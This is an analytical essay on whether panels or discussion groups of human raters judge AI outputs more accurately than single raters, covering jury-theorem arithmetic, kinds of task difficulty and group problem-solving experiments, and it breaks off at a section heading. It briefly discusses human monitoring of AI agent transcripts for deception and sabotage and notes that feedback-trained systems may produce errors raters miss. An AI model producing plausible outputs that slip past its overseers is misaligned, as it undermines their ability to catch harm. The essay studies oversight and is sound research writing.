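# Do Several Human Raters Judge AI Outputs Better Than One? Task Difficulty, Shared Errors and Scalable Oversight

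## Human raters, panels and three meanings of a hard task

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce. These raters, also called annotators or labellers, read an answer, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions and judge whether it is correct, safe, or better than another output. Developers use the verdicts to train the next version of a system, to measure the current one, and to catch harmful behaviour after release. They must also decide how many raters should judge each item. Three raters cost about three times as much as one, and the extra money is wasted if the other two only repeat the first one's verdict.

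### What raters do

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard way of training chatbots. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters first rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If more than one rater ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority rule. The developer then trains a reward model, a second program that scores how well any output meets the raters' criterion. Finally, further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the raters' comparisons themselves. With either approach, a rater's mistake about one item can affect the chatbot's outputs on many others, because the chatbot learns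 from it. Coyne also notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for choices such as how many raters to use and how to combine their rankings.

Fact-checking is a narrower task and easier to score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and chose among labels such as "Accurate", "Disputed" and "Unsupported". The researchers then reduced these labels to accurate or inaccurate and compared them with a reference answer, the verdict they treated as correct. Individual accuracy is the share of single raters' judgements that match the reference answer. In this study, the reference answers were themselves judgements by a set of more trusted human raters.

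Other raters read transcripts for signs of unsafe or deceptive conduct. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For 640 of the items, raters judged whether an AI agent's actions were unsafe. Another 570, a mix of short exchanges with a model and records of agents at work, concerned deception. The researchers included a dataset only if at least 90% of its reference answers were correct, which is a sensible threshold, but a rater could still be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that real monitoring is also difficult because nearly everything an auditor reads will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for a rare failure.

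### Why oversight still comes down to people

All of this depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one, which they often can't do. For example, a judge who reads a long program without running it may be unable to tell whether it works. Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. Voudouris and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describe the problem as how to "amplify a weak or sparse human feedback signal" so that people can use it to supervise systems stronger than themselves. The usual plan, as UK AISI describes it, is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. A rater might get help from an AI assistant, judge a debate between two AI systems, or check one small piece of a larger task.

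A person still decides something in each of these schemes. Shi and colleagues write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". AI judges now do better than most raters on many tasks, which is an argument for removing the person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that one fairly small model, GPT-5-mini, beat untrained raters by about 19 percentage points on average. But they also give reasons for keeping people involved: an AI judge may share blind spots with the system it is judging, whether a system's behaviour fits what people want is a question about people, and somebody has to decide whether the AI judge is any good.

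Oversight methods that depend on human judgement need that judgement to be good, and their designers have been optimistic about it. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current protocols assume that a single human can judge each piece of a divided task clearly and correctly. That will often be false for research on AI safety, the paper's subject. For example, someone has to decide how much one experiment bears on whether a new model is scheming, and experts may disagree about this however finely the task is divided. A natural response is to ask more than one person.

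### Panels and groups that talk

Researchers can pool the responses of several raters, or let raters discuss an item before they rate it. UK AISI lists these two methods as separate open questions.

In a panel, several raters judge the same item separately, and the developer then combines their verdicts. A majority vote takes the answer that more than half of the raters gave, while a plurality vote takes the most common answer, even if fewer than half gave it. Shi and colleagues used plurality votes of three raters, whom they call a committee, though each rater answers alone. An interacting group, whose members discuss the problem or work on it together and give one answer, is closer to what most people mean by a committee.

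Voting and discussion can go right and wrong for different reasons. Voting helps because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was closer to the truth than the winning guess. But a vote doesn't take the raters' reasons into account, so if only one of three raters spots the flaw in an answer, the panel passes it by two to one. In a discussion, that rater could point out the flaw and persuade the others, but the others could also wear that rater down. Bang and Frith describe Solomon Asch's experiment, in which actors gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines and the one real participant went along with them about 40% of the time.

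So results from one arrangement may not apply to the other. Jain, Xu and Shi and their colleagues all studied raters of AI outputs who worked apart, while much of the psychological evidence that groups do well on difficult problems comes from people working together.

### Better than whom?

A claim that groups do better also needs to say what they are compared with. One comparison is with the average individual, which is what a developer can expect from a rater picked at random. Another is with the best individual. A third is with the same number of people working separately, with their answers combined, which tests whether discussion adds anything beyond the benefit of having more people. Hill's 1982 review of experiments on groups and individuals kept these comparisons separate, but popular accounts often conflate them.

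Suppose three raters are right on 60%, 70% and 90% of items. Their average is 73.3%. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are:

(0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.834

A silent majority vote of the three people is therefore right on 83.4% of items. The jury theorem is the general result behind this kind of calculation. If the same three people instead discussed each item and got 80% right, the group would beat its average member by almost seven points but fall ten points short of its best member. It would also do worse than the silent vote, so the discussion would have done harm. The claim that "groups win" holds here only against the average member.

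The numbers in that example are invented, but a real experiment found the same pattern. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) gave people a puzzle in which they assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student values each room differently, some pairs may not share or live next door to each other, and the aim is the highest total value. Everyone did a first round alone. The researchers then put some participants into groups of three, who could chat by text, and had the others keep working alone. They compared the real groups with nominal groups, which were sets of three people who had worked alone. The real groups' solutions scored higher than those of a randomly chosen member of a nominal group, by 0.03 to 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval). They scored lower than those of the member with the best first-round score, by 0.001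 to 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval). Both gaps are small, and the second is barely statistically significant. Whether groups did better or worse than individuals therefore depends on which individual they are compared with.

The "best individual" in that experiment was the person who had done best earlier, so a manager could have identified them in advance. That is a fair test but a demanding one for AI oversight. A developer with a record of how each rater did on items with known answers can try to identify the best rater the same way. A developer who buys ratings from a large, changing online pool mostly can't, so the average individual is the more realistic alternative to a panel there. Panels can also beat their best member, and Bang and Frith cite studies of cancer diagnosis in which the majority view of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the single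 best doctor.

### Three meanings of "hard"

People who recommend asking several raters usually add that it helps on hard tasks. "Hard" can mean at least three things, and one AI answer can be hard to judge in all three ways.

Suppose a town council asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace an old steel bridge. The reply gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, but it opened in 1934. If raters have to supply the right year without looking it up, most will get it wrong, and their guesses will scatter across a decade or two. This item is hard in the sense that few individuals get it right, so individual accuracy, usually written *p*, is low.

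Further down, the model works out the cost of thirty years of repairs in a dozen steps, each using the figure from the step before. In the seventh step it counts an inspection fee twice. No step needs more than school arithmetic, but the total is right only if every step is, and a rater who stops checking carefully after the fifth will miss the error. Checking the total is a multi-part problem, difficult because it has many connected parts. Almaatouq and colleagues define complexity this way, by the number of components in a task and the number, strength and arrangement of the links between them. Their simplest kind of puzzle had six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a highly complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints.

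The reply ends with a steel beam that failed a crack test. The test detects 90% of cracked beams and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and one beam in a hundred is cracked. The model concludes that this beam is 90% likely to be cracked, which reads well but is badly wrong. Out of 1,000 beams, the test would flag nine of the ten cracked ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so the chance that a flagged beam is cracked is 9 in 108, or about 8%. Raters who fall for this mistake will all agree with the 90% figure instead of giving random wrong answers. An item is misleading if most raters choose the same wrong answer.

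These kinds of difficulty match three of the reasons Irving and Askell (2019) give in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* for expecting human judges to fail: missing knowledge, limited capacity for long computations, and bias. They also warn that advanced systems may give plausible answers whose errors are not obvious. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that has learned only from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what people approve of.

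Individual accuracy alone does not show which of the three meanings applies. Suppose 30% of raters give the right year for the bridge and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong years. Each wrong year then gets 7% of the votes, so with enough raters the right year will almost certainly win a plurality vote. If 30% also get the beam right but the other 70% all accept the model's figure, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though *p* is the same in both cases. This distinction disappears on yes-or-no items, because all the raters who are wrong give the same answer, and the vote is wrong whenever fewer than half of the raters are right. Many oversight questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a sentence is accurate or a plan is safe.

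Published accuracy figures measure difficulty only in the first sense. Xu and colleagues report individual accuracy of 79.8% on SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), 51.5% on questions about long texts, 43.8% on SHADE-Arena (agent transcripts for deception detection), and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions). Difficulty in this sense rises steeply across the four sets, but the percentages do not show how many steps each item took or whether the wrong answers varied or were mostly the same.

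Much of the case for using groups on hard problems concerns problems with connected parts. Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups were more efficient (a higher score for the time spent) than even the most efficient individuals on complex puzzles but not on simple ones. *Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a smaller online experiment with 85 people and the same kind of puzzle, found the opposite pattern, with working together improving scores on the simpler version and lowering them on the more complex one. Its "high-complexity" puzzle had eight students, six rooms and eight constraints, well short of the largest puzzles in the earlier study, so the two teams meant different things by "complex" even for the same kind of task.

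The result could also be different for AI outputs, because training on human feedback pushes a system towards outputs that look right to its judges, whereas nobody designed the room puzzle to win its solvers' approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the errors left after such training will tend to be the ones people miss. Is pooling judgements useful only on hard tasks, and if so, in which sense of hard? Does the answer hold when people are judging an AI system's work?

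## How the gain from a vote depends on difficulty

When raters vote without talking to each other, arithmetic goes some way towards settling whether pooling helps mainly on hard tasks.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half. It also assumes that the voters' answers are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right doesn't change the probability that another was. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the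 majority more likely to be wrong.

With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*):

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Subtracting the accuracy of a single rater leaves the gain:

gain = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

A more intuitive argument gives the same formula. The other two raters overrule any given rater only when both disagree with that rater. They correct a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)*p*² and overturn a right answer with probability *p*(1 − *p*)², and the gain is the difference between these probabilities. The gain is small on very easy items because there are few mistakes to correct. It is also small near *p* = 0.5, because the other two are almost as likely to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

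| Individual accuracy *p* | Majority of three | Gain in points | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 35.2% | −4.8 | +8% |
| 0.55 | 57.5% | +2.5 | −5.5% |
| 0.79 | 88.6% | +9.6 | −46% |
| 0.95 | 99.3% | +4.3 | −85.5% |

The gain is largest at *p* ≈ 0.79, where its slope, 6*p*(1 − *p*) − 1, is zero. So the advice to ask more people about harder items holds for three raters only down to about 79% accuracy. Below that, voting helps less as items get harder, and below 50% it lowers accuracy.

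Larger panels gain more, and their gain peaks on harder items. Five raters gain most at about *p* = 0.76 (14.7 points), nine at about 0.72 (20.4 points), and 101 at about 0.60. A very large panel is almost certain to be right on any item where *p* is clearly above one half, so it adds most where single raters are only slightly better than chance.

### Points gained and errors removed

The ranking is different in the last column of the table, which shows the share of a single rater's errors that the vote removes. This share is the gain divided by 1 − *p*, or *p*(2*p* − 1), and above *p* = 0.5 it keeps rising as items get easier. Out of 1,000 items, a panel of three cuts a single rater's errors from 50 to about 7 at *p* = 0.95, but only from 450 to 425 at *p* = 0.55.

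The right measure depends on what the verdicts are for. A developer buying training labels on a fixed budget wants as many extra correct labels as possible. At *p* = 0.79, two more judgements on each of 1,000 items produce a net 96 corrections, or about one for every 21 extra judgements. The net gain is 43 corrections at *p* = 0.95 (one per 47 extra judgements) and 25 at *p* = 0.55 (one per 81). But if a single missed error could do serious harm, as when raters check an AI agent's actions for sabotage, the developer should care more about the errors that remain. At *p* = 0.95, three raters reduce the error rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 138. At *p* = 0.55, they are still wrong on more than four items in ten, far too often for that purpose.

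The whole gain comes from items on which the raters disagree, because a unanimous panel gives the same verdict that any one of its members would have given. At *p* = 0.79, three raters split on about half of the items. A unanimous verdict is then right 98% of the time, but a two-to-one verdict is right only 79% of the time, exactly as often as a single rater. (This is true at any *p*, since two right and one wrong has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), two wrong and one right has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the ratio is *p* to 1 − *p*.)

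Frequent splits don't show that the raters are bad. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel that meets all of Condorcet's assumptions will look divided. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there are at least two advisers on each side in about 61% of cases. A narrow margin is still a reason to trust that verdict less. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

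### Yes-or-no questions and open answers

These figures are all for questions with two possible answers. Voting can help more on open questions. Suppose raters have to supply an answer themselves, wrong answers never coincide, and the developer picks at random when all three answers differ. If one rater is right and two are wrong, a yes-or-no vote gives the wrong answer, but an open vote still has a one-in-three chance of being right. This adds *p*(1 − *p*)² to the panel's accuracy, so the gain becomes *p*²(1 − *p*), which is never negative.

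At *p* = 0.40, three raters now gain 9.6 points and reach 49.6%, whereas they lose 4.8 points on a yes-or-no item. The gain also peaks on harder items than before, reaching 14.8 points at *p* = 2/3, and it is still 13.6 points at *p* = 0.55. The format hardly matters on very easy items. At *p* = 0.95, the gain is 4.5 points, compared with 4.3 on a yes-or-no item.

Most real questions fall between these two cases. Let *c* be the probability that two raters who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The other two raters correct a mistake when they agree on the right answer and spoil a right answer when they agree on the same wrong one, while the random tie-breaks cancel out. So the gain from three raters is:

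gain = *p*(1 − *p*)[*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)]

Setting *c* = 1 gives the yes-or-no formula, and *c* = 0 gives the formula for wrong answers that never coincide. In the steel bridge example, *p* was 0.3 for both questions. The question about the opening year has ten equally popular wrong answers, so *c* = 0.1, and a vote of three raters is 4.8 points more accurate than a single rater. For the question about the cracked beam, *c* = 1 and the vote is 8.4 points less accurate.

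List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved the corresponding result for large groups. With any number of options, the right one becomes almost certain to win a plurality vote as the group grows, provided each voter is more likely to choose it than any single wrong option. The vote can therefore be right even when most voters are wrong. If five options attract 35%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of voters, and the 35% option is correct, it wins outright 50.6% of the time with 11 voters and 88.3% of the time with 51. But the improvement is slow if a wrong option is nearly as popular as the right one. With three options at 40%, 35% and 25%, even 101 voters choose the right one only 69.2% of the time. This result is of limited use here because few developers will ask 101 people about one chatbot answer.

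A developer could ask raters a more open question, such as which step of a calculation is wrong instead of whether the calculation is correct. This would help if mistaken raters blamed different steps, because their votes would be split among several wrong answers. But raters who miss the error altogether will all answer that there isn't one, so on flawed outputs the most likely mistake stays the same however open the question is. This seems to me a serious limit on how much answer format can help oversight.

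### What an average hides

In the formulas, *p* is the raters' accuracy on one item, or on a set of equally hard items. Published accuracies are averages over many items, and Sasahara and colleagues warn that a benchmark average is not the same as the per-item *p*.

If individual raters are 75% accurate on every item, a majority vote of three gains 9.4 points. But raters could also average 75% by always judging half of the items correctly and flipping a coin on the rest. A vote then gains nothing, even with 3,001 raters, because the first half has no mistakes to correct and the majority of several coin flips is still right only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the jury theorem that covers this case. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which voters lean towards the truth, plus half the share on which they lean neither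 way. Here that is 50% plus 25%, or 75%.

Using average accuracy in the formula can also underestimate the gain. If raters have *p* = 0.75 on half of the items and always get the other half wrong, their average is 37.5%. The formula predicts a loss of 5.9 points at *p* = 0.375, but three raters gain 4.7. Xu and colleagues' average of 79.8% on short factual questions is almost exactly where the yes-or-no gain peaks, but a developer can't conclude from that average that asking three people would add 9.6 points.

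Mixed difficulty also undermines the independence assumption, even if the raters have never met. In the coin-flip example, a rater's mistake shows that the item is one of the uncertain ones, so the chance that the next rater is right falls from 75% to 50%. The encyclopedia describes a general dilemma. Independence is plausible only if one holds fixed whatever the voters share, such as the item and the evidence about it. But then most voters will be wrong on some items, and the theorem's other assumption fails.

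Adding raters can therefore raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose *p* is 0.95 on 60% of yes-or-no items and 0.45 on the remaining 40%, so that the average is again 75%. Three raters get 76.6%, five get 76.2%, 25 get about 72%, and 101 get about 66%. A small panel fixes most of the mistakes on the easy items, and extra raters then mainly make a wrong verdict more likely on the hard ones. Accuracy falls toward 60% as the panel keeps growing.

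Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern when they asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the same multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. On a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy first rose with the number of answers and then fell, because more answers kept helping on the easy questions and kept hurting on the hard ones. They call a question hard if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, which is also the condition under which a very large panel will choose a wrong answer.

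In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015) used simulations and mathematical analyses to average group accuracy over a range of difficulties, and found that groups of moderate size often did best. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly chosen members. This seems to conflict with the encyclopedia's result that larger groups always do at least as well, even when some items are misleading. But that theorem requires each value of *p* above one half to be at least as common as the value equally far below it, so accuracies of 55% must be at least as common as accuracies of 45%. The 60/40 mixture breaks this rule despite its respectable average, because no item has *p* = 0.55 to balance those at 0.45. A developer can't tell from the average whether the rule holds, so I would be wary of large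 panels without evidence about individual items.

Real votes can fall well short of the formula for other reasons too. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three AI classifiers, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 94.3% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time. The vote gained about 2 points over the average classifier, where independence predicts nearly 9. Mixed difficulty might explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine AI judges scored 72%, where independent votes would have given about 94%. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that gap, and the rest came from judges making the same mistakes.

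### Crowds that take an IQ test

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, seems like a good way to test this theory with people. It has 60 puzzles, ranging from very easy to very hard. Each is a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from up to eight options, only one of which is right. Researchers can take the most popular answer to each puzzle and score those answers as if one person had given them all.

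Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012), in *Crowd IQ*, pooled the answers of 138 British teenagers, who got 36 of the 60 puzzles right on average. The pooled score rose quickly with group size and levelled off at around 14 people, with an IQ of about 115 (the population average is 100). The theorem predicts small gains after the first dozen or so people, but it also predicts a much higher final score. If every puzzle had *p* = 0.6 and the wrong answers were spread evenly over seven options, a plurality vote of 14 people would be right on more than 99% of the puzzles. Judging by the spread of the teenagers' scores, an IQ of 115 corresponds to only about 42 right out of 60, or 70%. Some puzzles must therefore have had a wrong answer that was more popular than the right one. Bachrach and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a fall in the pooled score in very large crowds of people with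 IQs of 80 to 90.

In a companion study, *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to solve the 36 puzzles from the three harder sections. They gave full marks for the rest, as is usual for adults. One worker per puzzle produced an IQ of 122, and twelve produced 145. A second worker added nothing, as the theory predicts, because two raters who disagree produce a tie, and breaking ties at random leaves accuracy the same as one rater's, *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. Starting with two workers and asking more only when the vote was tied was cheaper. It produced an IQ of 136 with an average of 2.9 workers per puzzle, about the same IQ as asking five workers every time.

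Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, repeated the experiment with more data and got a smaller effect. They collected 8,093 answers from 221 workers to all 60 puzzles, formed virtual groups of 1 to 24 workers, took each group's most common answer and broke ties at random. A single worker per puzzle scored about the population average, and six scored about 115. Fifty workers had completed the whole test, so groups could also be compared with real individuals. Groups drawn from these fifty reliably beat their average member only when they had more than six members, and they never clearly beat their best member.

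The replication supports the general claim that pooling helps and that each extra person adds less. But Vercammen and colleagues, like the 2012 Mechanical Turk study, report only whole-test scores for each group size. Neither study can show whether the gain peaks on moderately easy puzzles or turns into a loss on the hardest ones, because a large gain on the middling puzzles could hide that loss in the overall score.

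The answers that Vercammen and colleagues collected could settle some of this. Someone could sort the puzzles by the share of single workers who got them right, then calculate the gain from three or six workers at each difficulty level. Results for the hardest puzzles would still need careful interpretation, because workers could look at a puzzle before deciding whether to answer it. Two of the hardest received only 96 and 101 answers, against an average of 135, and the people who skipped them were probably those most likely to get them wrong.

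## Why groups do better on problems with several parts, and how far the experiments bear it out

A vote can only select from answers that raters reached on their own. People who work on a problem together can also produce an answer that none of them had, because one may know how to start and another how to finish. This should matter most for problems with several parts.

### Shaw's puzzles

The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Marjorie Shaw published in 1932. In its first half, 21 students worked alone and another 20 worked in groups of four, all on the same three puzzles. In one, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river. The boat holds three people, only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there too. In another, missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river under similar restrictions. In the last, the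 Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of three discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The groups did far better, and Shaw thought this was partly because their members caught each other's mistakes. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation. A group of four has four chances to include someone who would have solved the puzzle alone. If each person solves it with probability *p*, and a group of *n* people succeeds whenever at least one member can solve it, then:

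group accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Formula's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

For the husbands and discs puzzles, the number of groups that succeeded was less than one above the prediction, so the formula could well be right. For the missionaries puzzle, the formula predicted no successes because no individual had solved it, yet three groups did. But 21 people are too few to show that nobody can solve a puzzle. If 5% of students could, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that all 21 would fail, and the formula would predict success for 19% of groups. The successes were also concentrated in some groups. Two groups solved all three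 puzzles and two solved none, while no individual solved more than one. Lorge and Solomon suggest that groups may have been better at learning from one puzzle to the next.

### One step or several

Shaw recorded that 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong in the puzzle about the husbands, but none of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon therefore considered another possibility, treating a puzzle as a series of steps. At each step the group needs one member who can do it, but this can be a different member each time.

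Suppose there are *k* steps, all equally hard, and that getting one right doesn't make a person more likely to get the next one right. Someone who solves the whole puzzle with probability *p* must then get each step right with probability *p*^(1/*k*), because *k* of these probabilities multiply to *p*. Applying the first formula to each step gives:

group accuracy = [1 − (1 − *p*^(1/*k*))ⁿ]ᵏ

The model predicts that 46% of groups will solve the husbands' puzzle if it has one step and 72% if it has two. In the experiment 60% solved it, but five groups are too few to tell which prediction is closer. Lorge and Solomon also tried a version of the model in which the same people may tend to succeed at both steps. If 15% of students can do both steps, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, then 61% of groups of four will succeed. About 13 percentage points of that come from groups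 in which no member could have solved the puzzle alone.

That is close to Shaw's 60%, but Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to match it. For the missionaries puzzle, they had to work backwards from the groups' success to guess how many individuals could solve it. Their paper therefore shows only that pooling of abilities could explain Shaw's results. Hoppe's 1962 thesis, *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, used their model as a baseline for new experiments. On a complex problem, pairs were less successful than the model predicted, and there was no sign that interaction gave them any further advantage.

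A worked example shows how strong the model's assumptions are. Three people each attempt a four-step calculation, and each has a 20% chance of getting the whole thing right, which means they get each step right about 67% of the time.

| How the three people's work is combined | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 20% |
| Vote on the final answers | 23% |
| Vote on each step | 31% |
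| Group recognises any final answer that is right | 49% |
| Group recognises any step that is right | 86% |

The calculation for the vote on final answers assumes that no two wrong answers are the same and that the group breaks ties at random. The calculation for the vote on each step assumes that everyone who gets a step wrong makes the same mistake. If no two people make the same mistake on a step, the figure for the vote on each step rises from 31% to 45%.

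Splitting the problem into steps therefore helps even when people only vote, but most of the advantage comes from members recognising a right step when one of them proposes it. On about 22% of steps, exactly one of the three people is right. A group that recognises right steps gets all of these correct, whereas a vote gets them wrong whenever the other two agree on a wrong answer. If the lone member persuades the others only half the time, and the group otherwise takes the majority's answer, its accuracy on the whole problem drops from 86% to 53%.

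The 86% also depends on people making mistakes on different steps. If anyone who gets one step right gets all four right, recognising right steps is no better than recognising right final answers, and the group succeeds only 49% of the time. If the steps are independent, the group's advantage grows with the number of steps. When each person has a 20% chance of solving the whole problem alone, three people who recognise every right step succeed 69% of the time with two steps and 97% of the time with ten. To keep individual accuracy at 20% over more steps, each step must be easier, so at least one of the three will nearly always get it right.

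### When the right answer wins

In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable, meaning that the rest of a group can be expected to see that it is correct once someone shows and explains it. The members must agree on a system for working out the answer, such as arithmetic, and they must have enough information to use it. Those who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

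Laughlin's experiments with letters-to-numbers puzzles come close to this ideal. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. In each round, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + D, gets the answer in letters, then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. In 2006, Laughlin and three colleagues reported that groups of three, four or five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of people working alone, and proposed more complex sums. Larger groups did no better than groups of three, but pairs did worse.

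These puzzles suit groups unusually well because every member can check the arithmetic and the experimenter corrects wrong guesses after each round. Raters of AI outputs rarely get such feedback.

People recognize a correct answer less reliably when they have to infer a general rule from examples, because a rule can fit every example so far and still be wrong. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin and colleagues, 1991) compared groups with the best, second-best, third-best and fourth-best of the people who worked alone. In the first experiment, groups were only as good as the second-best individual at finding the right rule, though they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible rules. In a second experiment, which allowed more time, groups matched the best individual at both.

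The first result may mean that a member who was right often needed a second person's support. In the four-step example, a group of three that accepts a right step only when at least two members have it would succeed 31% of the time, the same rate as voting on each step. The first experiment also gives little evidence that groups invent better answers together. With more information, groups proposed more rules that no member had suggested alone, but very few of these were correct.

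### What groups lose by working together

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner described a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity minus what it loses through faulty process. Lorge and Solomon's formulas describe potential productivity. Some losses come from coordination. For example, only one person can speak at a time, and a good suggestion may get lost while the group is discussing another. Other losses come from motivation, as people may try less hard when they expect someone else to do the work.

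Hill's 1982 review found that these losses are common. Groups usually did better than the average individual, but often worse than the best one and worse than pooling formulas predicted. Hill also warned that one exceptional person can outperform a committee, especially if the problem is complex and several committee members are weak. This is almost the opposite of the popular advice to give hard problems to groups. Extra steps in a problem give members more chances to fill each other's gaps, but also more to coordinate, so we can't tell from the formulas which effect will be larger.

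### Making the same task more complex

Almaatouq and colleagues varied complexity while keeping the task the same. They used room assignment puzzles at five levels of complexity, ranked by how long a computer program needed to find the best solution. After 1,200 people had done a first round alone, 828 took part in the comparison, which produced complete data for 196 groups of three and 234 individuals. Average scores fell from about 95% of the maximum on the simplest puzzle to about 85% on the most complex, and the average time rose from two minutes to six.

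Complexity changed how groups compared with individuals more in speed than in quality. At every level of complexity, groups scored between a randomly chosen individual and the best individual. On the simplest puzzles, groups were no faster than a randomly chosen individual. On the most complex ones, they were as fast as the fastest individual, which made them the most efficient.

Timestamps on every move show that groups reached a first solution sooner than individuals at every level of complexity. But groups spent longer trying alternatives after they had found their best solution, and longer agreeing to submit. This extra time was about the same on simple and complex puzzles, while the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity. Overall, groups were therefore slower than individuals on simple puzzles and faster on complex ones.

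Groups also failed about 14% of the time to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. If they had always submitted it, they would have come closer to those individuals but still not beaten them. The researchers suggest saving a group's best solution so that its members can return to it.

Almaatouq and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing each score by elapsed time, not by the total hours people worked, so the efficiency result is of limited use to a developer. Three people who spend six minutes together use 18 minutes of labour. To cost no more than one person at the same hourly rate, they would have to finish in a third of the time. Groups are a good choice when the answer is urgent, but these results don't show that groups make better use of a fixed budget.

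Nederhand and colleagues, who used video calls instead of text chat, seemed to find the opposite. Groups averaged 100% of the maximum score on the simpler puzzles and 90% on the more complex ones, while individuals averaged 94% on both. The difference on the complex puzzles was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.052), so the evidence that groups did worse on them is weak.

The evidence is weaker still because the analysis treated the 21 participants in each group condition as 21 separate results, although they formed only seven groups and each group gave one answer. The researchers had also planned for 152 participants but tested only 86. They left out one simple puzzle on which individuals had done unusually badly, though this probably reduced the groups' apparent lead on simple puzzles.

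The experiment also tested whether sharing the work makes a complex task feel less demanding. According to cognitive load theory, a person's working memory can handle only a few connected pieces of information at once, so a group should have an advantage when a task involves too many for one person. Participants rated their mental effort from 1 to 9. The average was about 3 for simple puzzles and 5 for complex ones, and it did not differ significantly between people in groups and people working alone. Either dividing the work didn't reduce the load much, or coordinating with the others took about as much effort as dividing the work saved.

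The video calls may have made it harder to divide the work. One member shared a screen for the group, and the others could easily leave the work to that person. In the earlier experiment, all three members could move students at the same time. If this explains the different results, the benefit of a group depends on whether the problem has separate parts and whether members can work on them separately.

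### Twenty tasks instead of one

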